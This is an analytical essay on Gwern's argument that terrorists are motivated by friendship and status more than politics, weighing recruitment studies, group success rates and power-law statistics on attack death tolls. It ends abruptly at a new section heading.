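# Gwern's "Terrorism Is Not About Terror" and why mass-harm attacks are rare

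## What the essay argues about why people become terrorists

In the 2009 essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that people join and stay in terrorist groups mainly for friendship, belonging and status. Scholars mostly define terrorism as violence against civilians for political ends, but Gwern thinks political change is usually not what motivates terrorists. If he is right, it is less surprising that terrorist groups rarely win what they demand and rarely kill as many people as they could.

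The essay first appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, where readers criticised it hard. Gwern then put it on his own site, gwern.net, with replies to his critics, and kept adding material for more than a decade; the latest links at the end date from 2023. The title follows a pattern used by the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a series of posts with titles of the form "X is not about X", such as "Politics isn't about Policy". Hanson suspects that the official purpose of an activity is often a poor guide to what people get out of it. One of Gwern's comments under the LessWrong post grew into a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, which argues from low death tolls that killing is not the main aim either. Gwern has since become well known for writing about AI, but this essay's argument does not involve AI.

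### The strategic model and its seven puzzles

The essay argues against the strategic model, the view that terrorists are rational actors who attack civilians to gain political ends. It takes this model, and most of its evidence, from the political scientist Max Abrahms. *What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms 2008) breaks the model into three assumptions: terrorists have fairly stable political goals, which are the ones in their organisation's platform; they weigh at least the most obvious ways of reaching those goals; and they choose terrorism when they expect a better political result from it than from the alternatives.

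Put like this, the model can fail. A group that kept changing its cause, or carried on fighting after it had won, would count against it. Abrahms went through the records of dozens of groups active since the late 1960s and listed seven habits that he thought did count against it:

1. Terrorist groups do not achieve their stated political goals by attacking civilians.
2. They never turn to terrorism as a last resort, and they seldom take the chance to become peaceful political parties.
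3. They reject compromises by reflex, even when the government offers large concessions.
4. Their political platforms keep changing.
5. They carry out most attacks anonymously, so the government cannot know what to concede or to whom.
6. Groups with identical platforms often attack each other more than their common enemy.
7. They refuse to disband after decades of failure, or after the original grievance has gone.

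Some of the essay's examples are hard to explain if terrorist groups are pursuing their stated political goals. The end of the Vietnam War annoyed the Red Army Faction, a West German Marxist group, because it left them without a cause, and they promptly took up the Palestinian one. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, were destroying other Tamil organisations that wanted the same thing. By Abrahms's count from a RAND database, 64 percent of terrorist attacks since 1968 had no known perpetrator.

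Abrahms took his alternative from organisation theory. In 1938 the management theorist Chester Barnard argued that people take part in organisations for personal rewards that may have little to do with the official purpose, the most important being a sense of solidarity. When members value one another's company above all, they will try to keep the organisation going even if that undermines its official goals. This makes the seven habits much less puzzling. A peace deal would break up the group, a cause that keeps changing can never be won, and a rival with the same platform competes for the same recruits. Abrahms concluded that terrorists are rational people who use terrorism primarily to form close bonds with other terrorists.

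Gwern adopted this view and put it more bluntly: "terrorism is not about terror; it's not even about politics. It's about socializing." He also gave more weight to status. He reasoned that if Muslims had joined al-Qaeda out of anger over Iraq sanctions or the Palestinians, they should have joined before September 11, 2001, in time to help strike back. Recruitment rose after the attacks, when the group was famous and membership was far more dangerous. The timing fits a desire to join a successful group, but it also fits a political motive, since the American response gave possible recruits a new grievance, and people could not have joined al-Qaeda before they had heard of it.

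Gwern's example of young Somali-Americans in Minneapolis also involves both friendship and politics. They left to fight in Somalia with the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Several dropped out of college together, and a friend described the recruitment as "a chain of friendship". But one of the students had pressed the others, asking why they were sitting in America "doing nothing for our people". It is hard to say whether friendship or politics moved them, and they may not have known themselves.

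### How people get in

Interviewers asked 1,100 Turkish terrorists why they had joined, and ten times as many said that their friends were members as cited the group's ideology. Abrahms took this figure from a talk that the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid gave to the Council of Europe in April 2007, and in his footnote Abrahms cites no study behind the talk. It is therefore unclear who did the interviews and whether the terrorists were in prison. This matters because prisoners may say they joined because of friends, rather than for the cause, in the hope of seeming less dangerous.

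Two other Turkish studies, whose sources can be described, show the same pattern less strongly. Kule (2007), *Socialization Process of the Individuals Who Join Terrorist Organizations in Turkey*, used court records on members of the Kurdish separatist PKK, the Marxist DHKP-C and the religious organisation Turkish Hizbullah. Friends had brought in 46.9 percent of them, relatives 9.8 percent, close family 8.8 percent and lovers 1.5 percent, a total of 67 percent.

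*Recruitment Process of Terrorist Organizations* (Teymur, Sahliyeh and colleagues, 2007) uses captured questionnaires that the DHKP-C, a Marxist organisation, had given to its own candidates for senior membership. The candidates had good reason to stress their Marxism because they were seeking promotion, but 32 percent said that friends had drawn them in and 24 percent named a relative, compared with 15 percent who credited the group's publications.

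But who introduced people to the group and why they joined are separate questions. Of the same DHKP-C candidates, 41 percent already had ties to a leftist party, and 40 percent had lost a relative or friend in a terrorist incident. Kule retells two life stories that show the difference. A girl arrested by police at 17 had written, in a report for her organisation, that she joined because "they showed me attention". A student who had come to Istanbul to train as a teacher also joined through a friend, a roommate who had spent months arguing with her about the Kurds and the PKK. A count of introductions would put both under "friends", but only the first gives much support to the social explanation.

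The best-known numbers come from the psychiatrist Marc Sageman, who used open sources to compile biographies of about 172 members of the global jihadist movement for his 2004 book *Understanding Terror Networks*. Nearly two-thirds had joined together with a small group of friends or had a longtime friend already inside. Sageman had no comparison group of similar men who did not join. That matters less than usual here, because very few people anywhere have a longtime friend in the jihad, so a share of two-thirds among those who joined still points to a large effect. Abrahms adds a 2007 West Point study of 516 detainees at Guantanamo Bay, in which knowing a member of al-Qaeda predicted turning to terrorism better than belief in jihad did.

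The evidence that recruits are lonely is much thinner. Abrahms believes that terrorist groups attract alienated people, and notes that Sageman classed 80 percent of the jihadists he studied as outcasts: immigrants or immigrants' children who had never fitted into society. But Abrahms concedes in a footnote that many of them were married, though he adds that most researchers think jihadists in general are overwhelmingly single.

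The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his team interviewed 32 of the 34 families of suicide bombers who had attacked in Israel and the Palestinian territories before 1998, along with surviving attackers and captured recruiters. The bombers were much like their neighbours in schooling, income and personality, and they did not lack friends, fathers or jobs. Almost all were unmarried, but this means little because their average age was in the early twenties, when many men are unmarried.

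Merari stressed the organisation's role. Recruiters picked young men without families of their own, trainers formed cells of three to six whose members committed to one another to die, and each man then sealed the promise, usually in a video testament. In this sequence, friendships matter mostly after a man has joined, because they make it hard to leave. Gwern cites similar findings from a study of former Colombian guerrillas. Those who stayed until their groups disbanded did so because of social and practical needs and because membership made them feel important, but also because of shared beliefs and a lack of other options.

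The psychologist Brian Barber surveyed 900 Muslim adolescents in Gaza about the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. His is one of the few surveys in the essay that isn't limited to recruits. Violence had little connection with depression or antisocial behaviour, and those most involved showed strong pride and social cohesion. Throwing stones, which 81 percent of the boys reported, is very different from joining a terrorist cell, but these adolescents were not outcasts looking for friends.

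Some members of terrorist groups know little about politics, which is the best support for the idea that politics comes second. In a study of the Irish Republican Army that Abrahms cites, nearly half of the interviewees were unaware of the discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland, even though the group regularly mentioned it in its statements. Leaders can be vague too. When asked what society he hoped to create, the founder of the Red Army Faction answered, "That is not our concern." This ignorance is evidence against the idea that recruits study a group's programme and then join. But they could still have simpler political feelings that don't depend on a programme, such as hatred of an army or loyalty to a people.

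### Pay and marriage

Money is the other obvious private motive. Gwern makes extensive use of a 2010 study by RAND, an American policy institute, of the detailed financial records of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Most of the group's costs were for personnel. It kept paying imprisoned members and the families of dead members, but even counting those payments, members gave up at least half of their lifetime income. The central administration in Anbar province had to send its local branches about $2,700 for each additional attack, although the materials were cheap. Gwern asks how much of this overhead would be necessary if the members were really dedicated to the cause.

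The ledgers suggest that greed is unlikely to have been the main motive, unless members were skimming a lot of money, which the researchers could not measure. They don't show whether members joined for company or out of conviction, since a believer would also accept lower pay. The lost income also may not have felt like a sacrifice. The RAND team noted that enlisted soldiers in the US Army behave as if they discounted future money at rates as high as 57.2 percent a year, which makes a dollar next year worth about 64 cents today. Young men who think like that hardly notice what they will not earn at 50. As for the overhead, even dedicated members may need a salary if they have families to feed, and more money reliably produced more attacks, as a strategist would want.

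As evidence, Gwern cites a story about how the Palestinian movement Fatah used marriage to disband Black September, its unit that attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman heard the story from a senior Fatah general and recounted it in *The Atlantic*. According to the general, when Fatah's leaders no longer needed the unit, they had about a hundred young women brought to Beirut and introduced to its members. Any member who married one of the women would receive $3,000, an apartment with a gas stove, a refrigerator and a television, and a nonviolent job with the Palestine Liberation Organization. Couples who had a baby within a year would receive another $5,000. The general said that all the men married, and that afterwards none would agree to travel abroad, because they feared being arrested and losing their wives and children.

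If this happened as told, men whose own commanders thought them ready to die for the cause gave it up for a wife and a home. But the only source is an unnamed general who helped devise the scheme and described it as a complete success many years later. The offer also included cash, housing and a job, and it came when the leadership wanted the violence to stop, so the story can't show what effect marriage had on its own. Gwern uses the story only for what it suggests about motive and does not recommend the method. In a footnote, he quotes a very different account of the same unit, in which Yasir Arafat's rivals planned attacks such as Munich to take power from the moderates in the Palestinian leadership. Both accounts could be true if the leaders had political aims and the men under them wanted something else.

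Another footnote fits badly with the marriage story. It quotes a newspaper report on a restricted study by MI5, the British security service, of people involved in terrorism in Britain. Most of those over 30 had steady relationships, and most had children. MI5 warned against assuming that a man with a wife and children is less likely to commit terrorism, which is close to the opposite of the lesson from Beirut. Gwern cites the report to show that terrorists are not mad, and it supports him on that point. Its finding that many were religious novices who did not practise regularly also helps his case, since such people are unlikely to have joined for the theology. But the fathers in the study are hard to reconcile with any version of the theory in which terrorists are single men who lack company, or women, though they are consistent with the version in which people follow their friends.

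### Why not somewhere safer?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Terrorism is not about Terror*, one reader asked why people who want company "don't just go down the pub", where they are far less likely to end up dead or in prison. Gwern replied by asking why terrorists, if they want to kill, attack so seldom and with such elaborate and ineffective plans. He suggested that elaborate plans are the ones friends enjoy talking about. His reply argues against bloodlust as a motive, which the reader had not proposed.

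Abrahms gives a better answer, citing political psychologists who think that danger and sacrifice make terrorist groups much more close-knit than other voluntary associations, including the company at a pub. Sageman likewise thought that friendships formed in the jihad felt more intense than others, as friendships formed in combat do, and that they also took on a sacred meaning. But if this answer is right, the cause is part of what makes the company worth having, and social motives become harder to separate from political ones.

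The same reader pointed out that people everywhere like to socialise, yet some societies have far more terrorism than others. Sociability can't explain that difference, and political conflict is the obvious candidate. The social explanation therefore accounts much better for who joins an existing violent group nearby than for why such a group exists.

Gwern answers the apparent counterexample of lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without a group's direction, by arguing that most of them had social ties. Timothy McVeigh, for example, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had lived with other extremists. Gwern treats truly solitary attackers, such as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as very rare and attributes their attacks to causes like mental illness. This risks making the theory impossible to disprove, since nearly everyone has some social ties. Gwern does make one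 testable prediction, that people who only take part in jihad online will tend to be harmless because online friends are worse at shaming anyone into action. But he then describes several men who attacked or tried to after contact with the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, which for some included exchanging emails, and he counts this contact as social too.

Another difficulty is that the argument draws a conclusion about individuals from seven puzzles about organisations. In *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues replied to Abrahms that a strategic account can explain all seven if it considers the relations between leaders and the people they depend on. Charities and political parties also outlive their purposes, but this does not show that their members never cared about those purposes. Abrahms later put more weight on the chain of command, reporting in *Why Groups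 Use Terrorism* (2015) that operatives further from the leadership have more autonomy and are more inclined to attack civilians. That is still an argument against the strategic model, but it no longer depends on what recruits hoped to gain by joining.

When researchers ask about motives directly, they find a mix. The United States Institute of Peace examined 2,032 foreigners who had gone to fight for al-Qaeda, mostly through interviews with detainees. According to the *Global terrorism index 2015* (2015), the search for an identity came first, followed by anger, status and thrill-seeking. Two of these four motives are close to what Gwern describes, but anger need not be. Mink (2015), in *It's about the group, not god*, put social factors ahead of politics, poverty and religion after interviewing hundreds of accused jihadists, but called that experience anecdotal. Haner, Wichern and Fleenor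 (2018), in *The Turkish Foreign Fighters and the Dynamics behind Their Flow*, criticized many studies of foreign fighters for relying on press reports and court files, or on small, non-random samples.

More recent work tends to consider both the person and the group. Karunasena (2026), in *Understanding Terrorism*, used media interviews and testimony from current and former members of ISIS, al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab to argue that the two reinforce each other. People with private motives, such as humiliation or deprivation, are drawn to a group whose agenda seems to match them. Once they join, shared norms make violence look righteous, and the hardships they have been through together make leaving difficult. This account includes both friendship and politics, and is probably nearer the truth than an explanation based on either alone. But the evidence again comes only from people who joined.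 Abrahms admitted in 2008 that his field had few representative samples and controlled studies. To find out how much friendship matters by itself, someone would have to compare recruits with men who had the same friends and grievances but stayed at home.

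## Whether terrorism achieves political ends

The social explanation is most needed if terrorism fails politically. If attacks on civilians regularly won territory or changed laws, the desire for those results would be enough to explain the attacks, and friendship would explain only how people joined. Published success rates range from zero to more than half, mainly because researchers count different things.

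### The success rates

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compares the stated goals of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what those groups achieved. Together they had 42 policy objectives. Abrahms scored the results generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism even where a peace process may have helped, but he still found only three successes. The Lebanese group Hezbollah drove out multinational peacekeepers in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka's coast from 1990. The Tigers' gains ended with their defeat in 2009.

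Gwern misdescribes this result. The essay first gives a success rate of 0 percent, then corrects it to 7 percent on the grounds that Abrahms had looked at a larger set of 42 groups. But the 42 are the objectives of the same 28 groups, and both figures come from the same article. The 0 percent is the success rate for attacks on civilians, and the 7 percent is the rate for attacks of any kind.

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008) used a RAND database to track 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 27 ended because they had achieved their goals. Another 244 were still active in 2006, and 136 had splintered, with their members continuing in other groups. The groups that achieved their goals make up about 4% of all 648, or about 10% of the 268 left after excluding the active and splintered groups.

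| Denominator | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives of the 28 listed groups | 3 of 42 | 7% |
| The same objectives, with limited successes included | 7 of 42 | 17% |
| All groups, 1968–2006 | 27 of 648 | 4% |
| Groups that had ended, including those that splintered | 27 of 404 | 7% |
| Groups that had ended and whose members mostly gave up terrorism | 27 of 268 | 10% |

The 4 percent figure is too low because it counts every group still fighting as a failure, and the 10 percent figure is too high because it leaves out groups that fell apart without achieving anything. Abrahms's sample includes only groups that were still active in 2001, so it leaves out groups that had won and stopped, as well as those the police had already broken up.

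Jones and Libicki thought terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the 27 victories. The Armenian Resistance Group, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, which the group had not brought about. They made an exception for the African National Congress (ANC), which fought apartheid in South Africa. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a professor of strategy who re-examined the same groups in her 2009 book *How Terrorism Ends*, put the success rate below 5 percent and disagreed about the ANC. In a review of the book, Abrahms quotes her view that such groups won "despite the use of violence against innocent civilians".

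Other endings are harder to classify. Jones and Libicki put 114 of the 268 groups, or 43 percent, under "politics", meaning that they took up peaceful methods. Some had won real concessions first. The Mozambican rebels of RENAMO, for example, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and took 112 seats in the national assembly two years later. Others were tiny, like a French left-wing group that briefly turned to violence over the war in Afghanistan and then went back to protest. The 43 percent is therefore not a success rate, but it does weaken Abrahms's claim that terrorist groups seldom take the chance to become peaceful parties.

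A low success rate would not make terrorism a bad choice if the alternatives were worse. Abrahms points out that economic sanctions work about 34 percent of the time, but only states can impose them, so a fairer comparison is with other things a movement could do. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to a 2012 article by Abrahms that Gwern quotes, they found that governments were significantly more likely to give way to nonviolent campaigns. The violent campaigns they studied included attacks on soldiers, so this is evidence about violence in general rather than terrorism in particular. It is also weak evidence about very small groups, since a movement that can bring out crowds has options that a few dozen people do not.

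### Partial gains

The political scientist Robert Pape, who studies suicide attacks, arrived at a much higher figure. He linked six of eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 to significant policy changes by the target state, and argued that such attacks had increased largely because terrorists had learned that the attacks work. A contributor to his later book *Cutting the Fuse*, summarising the argument in the Washington Examiner, wrote that groups use suicide terrorism to force armies out of land the groups consider their homeland. Pape thinks terrorists often want the same things as their neighbours but are more optimistic about what violence can achieve.

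Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey, and that Pape treated small gains as victories. Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in the same period.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. Abrahms compares it with everything the group demanded, and Pape with what the group had before. Pape's measure is closer to how bargaining works, since people often demand more than they expect to get. But it also counts changes that might have happened anyway as gains from violence. Neither measure shows what the same people would have got without attacking civilians, which would be the most useful comparison.

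When the essay first appeared, a LessWrong reader asked whether Britain would have talked to the IRA, or Israel given territory to the Palestinians, without terrorism. Gwern answered that the IRA had wanted a united Ireland and that Northern Ireland still exists. The reader replied that by that standard almost nobody in politics achieves their objectives, including American presidents. Gwern then listed the laws and wars that George W. Bush had pushed through. That is a good answer about presidents, but it doesn't show what the IRA would have obtained peacefully.

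The IRA made political gains but fell well short of its aim. The 1998 Belfast Agreement left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, but it also dealt with the province's government, constitutional changes and paramilitary prisoners. Jones and Libicki treat it as a political settlement. Abrahms's 7 percent doesn't include the agreement, because the only Irish group in his sample is a splinter, the Real IRA.

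The Palestine Liberation Organization is also missing from his sample, although several other Palestinian groups are in it. By 1988 it had endorsed a two-state solution, with East Jerusalem as the Palestinian capital and a right of return for refugees, and it has obtained neither. It did gain attention. Eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israelis at the Munich Olympics, the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasir Arafat to speak. In a footnote, Abrahms accepts that terrorism often brings such gains and quotes Bruce Hoffman's doubt that the Palestinians could have had this one otherwise, but he left them out because he was measuring changes in policy. In the short run, the Munich attack made concessions less likely. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israel's reprisals and kept its policy of not recognising the PLO.

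### Civilians or soldiers

Hezbollah is the clearest success of the three. It has not achieved the Islamic regime in Lebanon that its 1985 manifesto also called for, but the withdrawals of 1984 and 2000 were large concessions. Hezbollah mostly attacked soldiers, however, and both withdrawals followed attacks on armies. If terrorism means violence against civilians, these were successes of guerrilla warfare rather than terrorism.

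According to Abrahms's table, groups that mainly attacked civilians had 28 of the 42 objectives in his sample and achieved none of them. Groups that mainly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats achieved three of their 14. Abrahms concluded that the choice of target matters more than anything else.

There are too few cases to be sure of that, and the groups differ in other ways. All three successes also involved territory, which a government can hand over more easily than it can change its political system. Size may matter too. Jones and Libicki found that groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. An organisation big enough to fight an army might do better whatever it attacked.

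Abrahms explains why attacking civilians in particular should fail by drawing on the psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people tend to infer what someone wanted from what their action caused. In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010), Abrahms gives Jones's example of a boy who sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter and concludes that she wanted to shut out the noise. Similarly, people whose neighbours have died in an attack conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, even if what the attackers actually demand is a strip of land. A government that believes this sees no point in making concessions.

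Some evidence on voters and hostage-takers fits this account. In research that Gwern cites, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that deaths from terrorism in Israel increased local support for right-wing parties that opposed accommodation. Such parties sometimes make deals, so a vote for one is not quite a refusal to concede. Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler found more direct evidence in international hostage crises between 1978 and 2005, where hostage-takers who harmed their captives were less likely to get their demands met. However, some may have harmed their captives because the talks were already going badly.

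### Leaders and members

The success rates and the recruitment studies may not conflict, because the rates are for organisations and the studies are mostly about the people who join them. Members might join for their friends while leaders pursue a political strategy, much as a soldier can enlist for the pay and the company while his government fights over a border.

Chenoweth and colleagues replied to Abrahms in the journal *International Security*, focusing on relations between leaders and constituents. They welcomed his criticism of the strategic model and agreed that it exposed real gaps, but thought he had rejected the model without enough evidence. The psychologist Clark McCauley likewise says that researchers in his field have moved towards seeing terrorists, or "at least terrorist leaders", as rational.

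Some leaders did oppose attacks on civilians for strategic reasons. In the months before his death, Osama bin Laden told his lieutenants to stop attacking Western civilians because the attacks were not influencing Western governments as he wanted. Che Guevara and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap had given their fighters similar warnings. Abrahms later found that operatives further from the leadership are more inclined to attack civilians, which fits this pattern. The attacks that do a group the most political damage may often be ones its leaders would have preferred to prevent.

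But leaders depend on their members, and if those members value comradeship and excitement, a leader who calls off the fighting may lose them to a rival. The al-Qaeda military strategist Abul-Walid complained that the group changed targets so hastily that its campaign amounted to "random chaos". His complaint suggests that the group as a whole was not following a coherent strategy, but that at least one senior member thought it should.

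### Process goals

In the 2012 article, Abrahms distinguishes outcome goals, the political changes a group says it wants, from process goals, which keep the group going. He accepts that attacks on civilians can serve process goals by bringing media attention, recruits and outside support, improving morale, and wrecking peace talks. For Gwern, this supports the social explanation, because a group that thrives without achieving its political goals is still giving its members what they need.

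A strategist would want most of these things too. A movement needs recruits and money to win, and large groups win far more often than small ones, so a small group that concentrates on growing may be planning sensibly. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, who defend the strategic model, treat several process goals as strategies. A group may attack to provoke a government into a crackdown that drives people to the group's side, or to look more committed than its rivals. Their 2002 article *Sabotaging the Peace* is about wrecking negotiations. Abrahms cites it for the claim that terrorists are "surprisingly successful in their aims", but those aims are quite different from the 42 he counted.

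The Oslo accords of the 1990s between Israel and the PLO show how hard it can be to tell whether a group is acting for political ends or for its own survival. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad increased their attacks and helped derail the accords. Abrahms believes they did this to keep their organisations alive, since the accords would have advanced their stated territorial aims. But his 2006 table lists both groups' aims as destroying Israel and establishing a state in all of historic Palestine. If they really wanted that, they had a political reason to wreck a compromise that left Israel in place. Clearer evidence that survival came first would be a group rejecting an offer that met all its demands, or taking up a new cause after winning, but such cases are much rarer than spoiled negotiations.

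### Propaganda without a signature

In the same LessWrong discussion, another reader suggested that terrorists want publicity, citing the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt's book *Terror and Consent*. As the reader summarised it, Bobbitt thinks terrorists have the same aims as propagandists, which would explain why they prefer spectacular attacks to efficient ones. Gwern replied that most attacks are anonymous, and that an attack is poor propaganda if nobody knows what cause it is meant to promote. When the reader listed a dozen famous attacks whose perpetrators are known, Gwern answered that people remember those and forget the anonymous ones.

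Abrahms's figures of 64 percent overall and three out of four for the years after September 11, 2001, are weaker evidence than they look. Jones and Libicki note that RAND's database covered only international attacks until 1998 and then added domestic ones, so some of the increase may come from the change in coverage. Many of the later cases were in Iraq, where American forces often could not tell which side was responsible. The perpetrator of an attack may also have been obvious to people living nearby, even if an American database lists the perpetrator as unknown.

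The percentages also give every attack equal weight, and most attacks are small. Bobbitt's view is about spectacular attacks, and it could be true of them even if nobody claimed responsibility for most roadside bombs.

Gwern's own theory also has trouble explaining anonymous attacks. A group that wants status and new members should want to take credit, since nobody can admire it for an attack without knowing it was responsible. If members care only about their standing with one another, the group has no need to claim attacks publicly, but then the theory can't rely on public fame, which Gwern thinks drew recruits to al-Qaeda after 2001. Both theories need another reason for groups to stay silent, such as fear of retaliation or embarrassment over an unpopular killing.

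### From failure to motive

Even if terrorism almost always fails politically, as most of these studies suggest, that doesn't show that terrorists want something else. People who buy lottery tickets nearly always lose, but they still want the money. In 2006, Abrahms addressed this by borrowing a distinction from the economist Herbert Simon, who called a choice substantively rational if it achieves its goals and procedurally rational if the reasoning behind it was sound, whatever the result. Abrahms said he was testing only whether terrorism is substantively rational.

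He also assumed in 2006 that a group's stated objectives were a stable and reliable guide to its real intentions, since he needed something to score the group against. This assumption is hard to reconcile with his 2008 argument about changing platforms and friendship, because if the stated objectives were never the real ones, a group that missed them did not really fail.

The simplest alternative is that terrorists want political change but misjudge how to get it. By 2012 Abrahms himself thought this view had better support than the idea that they are irrational. In a passage that Gwern quotes in a footnote, Abrahms points out that bin Laden modelled the September 11 attacks on three victories: the American and French withdrawal from Lebanon, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the American withdrawal from Somalia. All three followed attacks on soldiers. Hamas leaders also cited Lebanon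 as proof that bombing buses in Jerusalem would work. These men drew the wrong lesson from the record, but the fact that they studied it suggests they wanted political results.

Abrahms went further in a later book, *Rules for Rebels*, where he blamed much of the failure on the stupidity of militant leaders. In a discussion of the book on H-Diplo/ISSF, Cronin objected to his calling them dunces and idiots. Martha Crenshaw, another terrorism scholar, found it hard to tell whether he thought stupidity varied between leaders or was common to them all. Either way, leaders who fail because of bad strategy are still trying to act strategically.

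Terrorist groups' long record of failure counts against the version of the strategic model in which groups weigh the evidence well and choose what works. It counts much less against political motives. Gwern has to reason like the boy in Jones's example and infer that, because terrorist groups produce close friendships and very little political change, friendship must have been the goal. That may be true of many members, but the evidence has to come from the members themselves, and the success rates add little to it.

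## Why attacks that kill very many people are rare

Gwern argues that if killing were terrorists' main aim, they would be better at it. He reasons similarly about their politics. "Efficacy sometimes reveals what people really want," he writes in the companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*. Most terrorists are ineffective killers, and some groups spend years and large sums of money on plots that kill few people or none.

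Gwern's evidence is mostly death tolls. In the database he consulted, only 35 percent of terrorist attacks had injured anyone. Yet some individuals without an organisation have killed dozens of people within hours. Woo Bum-kon, a South Korean policeman, killed at least 56 people in 1982 after an argument with his girlfriend. Omar Mateen killed 49 in Orlando in 2016, and a month later Mohamed Lahouaiej Bouhlel killed at least 84 in Nice. None of the three prepared much, whereas organised groups often favour elaborate plots. Gwern again attributes that preference to sociability.

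The comparison is lopsided because Gwern took his individuals from the top of a list ranked by number of victims and compared them with ordinary terrorist attacks. The deadliest group attacks have killed far more people. The September 11, 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000, and the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 1,150 deaths in the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. Some of Gwern's individuals were also terrorists by most definitions. The Islamic State inspired Mateen, and Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, left a 1,500-page manifesto. Their death tolls are hardly evidence that terrorists don't want to kill. Any explanation of why mass killing is rare still has to account for the fact that one person with little skill can kill dozens, as these cases show.

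### What the casualty records show

Gwern is right about the typical attack. The *Global Terrorism Database (GTD)*, maintained by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and about half of them killed nobody. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in Tracking Global Terrorism Data* gives an older breakdown of the same data, in which 19 percent of attacks killed one person and 13 percent killed two to four.

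Recent figures look similar. For 2025, the Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks, or fewer than two per attack. The deadliest killed 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso and was the only attack that year to kill more than 100 people, compared with five such attacks in 2024.

Death totals vary widely by source. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) reports more than 44,000 deaths for 2014, the worst year in its records. The institute, which uses a different database, reports 10,882 for 2015, the worst year in its own. START includes dead attackers, but they made up only about a quarter of its total in 2019, so they can't account for most of the gap. In both sources, most attacks kill few people.

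An attack that kills nobody may still have achieved its aim. Nepal had 200 attacks in 2019, largely because a Maoist faction was damaging telecommunications towers. START judged that 98 percent of the attacks killed nobody and were not meant to injure anyone. Cases like this support Gwern's claim that killing is often not the aim, though the faction may have spared people for political reasons. However, a failed attempt at mass harm can also look like a small attack in a database. Death tolls therefore show how rarely anyone succeeds in killing hundreds of people, but are weaker evidence of how rarely anyone tries.

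### Why the average misleads

Death tolls from terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most attacks are small and a few very large ones account for much of the total harm. They don't cluster around their average as people's heights do, so an average of two deaths per attack makes terrorism look less dangerous than it is.

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) examined a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and 2006. The 9,101 attacks with recorded deaths killed 4.35 people on average, but the September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the recorded deaths. To show how unfamiliar this pattern is, they pointed out that if Americans' heights followed it, with roughly the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

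They found that the deadlier attacks follow a power law, in which the number of attacks that kill exactly *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −α, where the exponent α is a constant. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) puts α at about 2.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people. Counting the attacks that kill at least *x* people means adding up all the larger death tolls too, which lowers the exponent by one, to 1.4. Each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll therefore makes attacks about 25 times rarer (10 to the power 1.4).

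| Attacks that kill at least | Share of attacks that kill 10 or more | Share of the deaths in those attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | all | 100% |
| 100 people | 1 in 25 | 40% |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 630 | 16% |

The last column comes from a formula in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. With each tenfold step in size, attacks become 25 times rarer but ten times deadlier, so total deaths fall only by a factor of 2.5. Half of the attacks in this range kill fewer than about 16 people, yet the average is 35. An estimate of the danger based on a few dozen attacks would probably be too low, because the attacks that raise the average would not have happened yet. For the same reason, a year like 2025 is weak evidence that the danger has passed. In 2023, a single attack caused 13 percent of the world's deaths from terrorism.

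The power law suggests that September 11 was not a fluke, although Gwern wrote that the years since seem to show it was. With an exponent of 2.4, about one in 2,600 of the attacks that kill at least ten people would kill 2,749 or more. Clauset and Woodard's records for 1968 to 2007 contain roughly a thousand attacks that killed at least ten, so the chance of at least one as large as September 11 is about one in three. They estimated the chance at 11 to 35 percent, after allowing for uncertainty about the exponent and trying two other curves.

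Clauset and Woodard also put the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 at 19 to 46 percent if attacks stayed as frequent as in 2007, and at 4 to 12 percent if they became five times rarer. None occurred, which is compatible with either range. In an editorial on the paper, Paddock (2013) noted that other statisticians had questioned its assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging process. Clauset and Woodard had also warned that new technology and politics would probably break this assumption in the long run. Their curve also reflects whatever was holding attacks back, without showing what that was.

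### Few people want mass death

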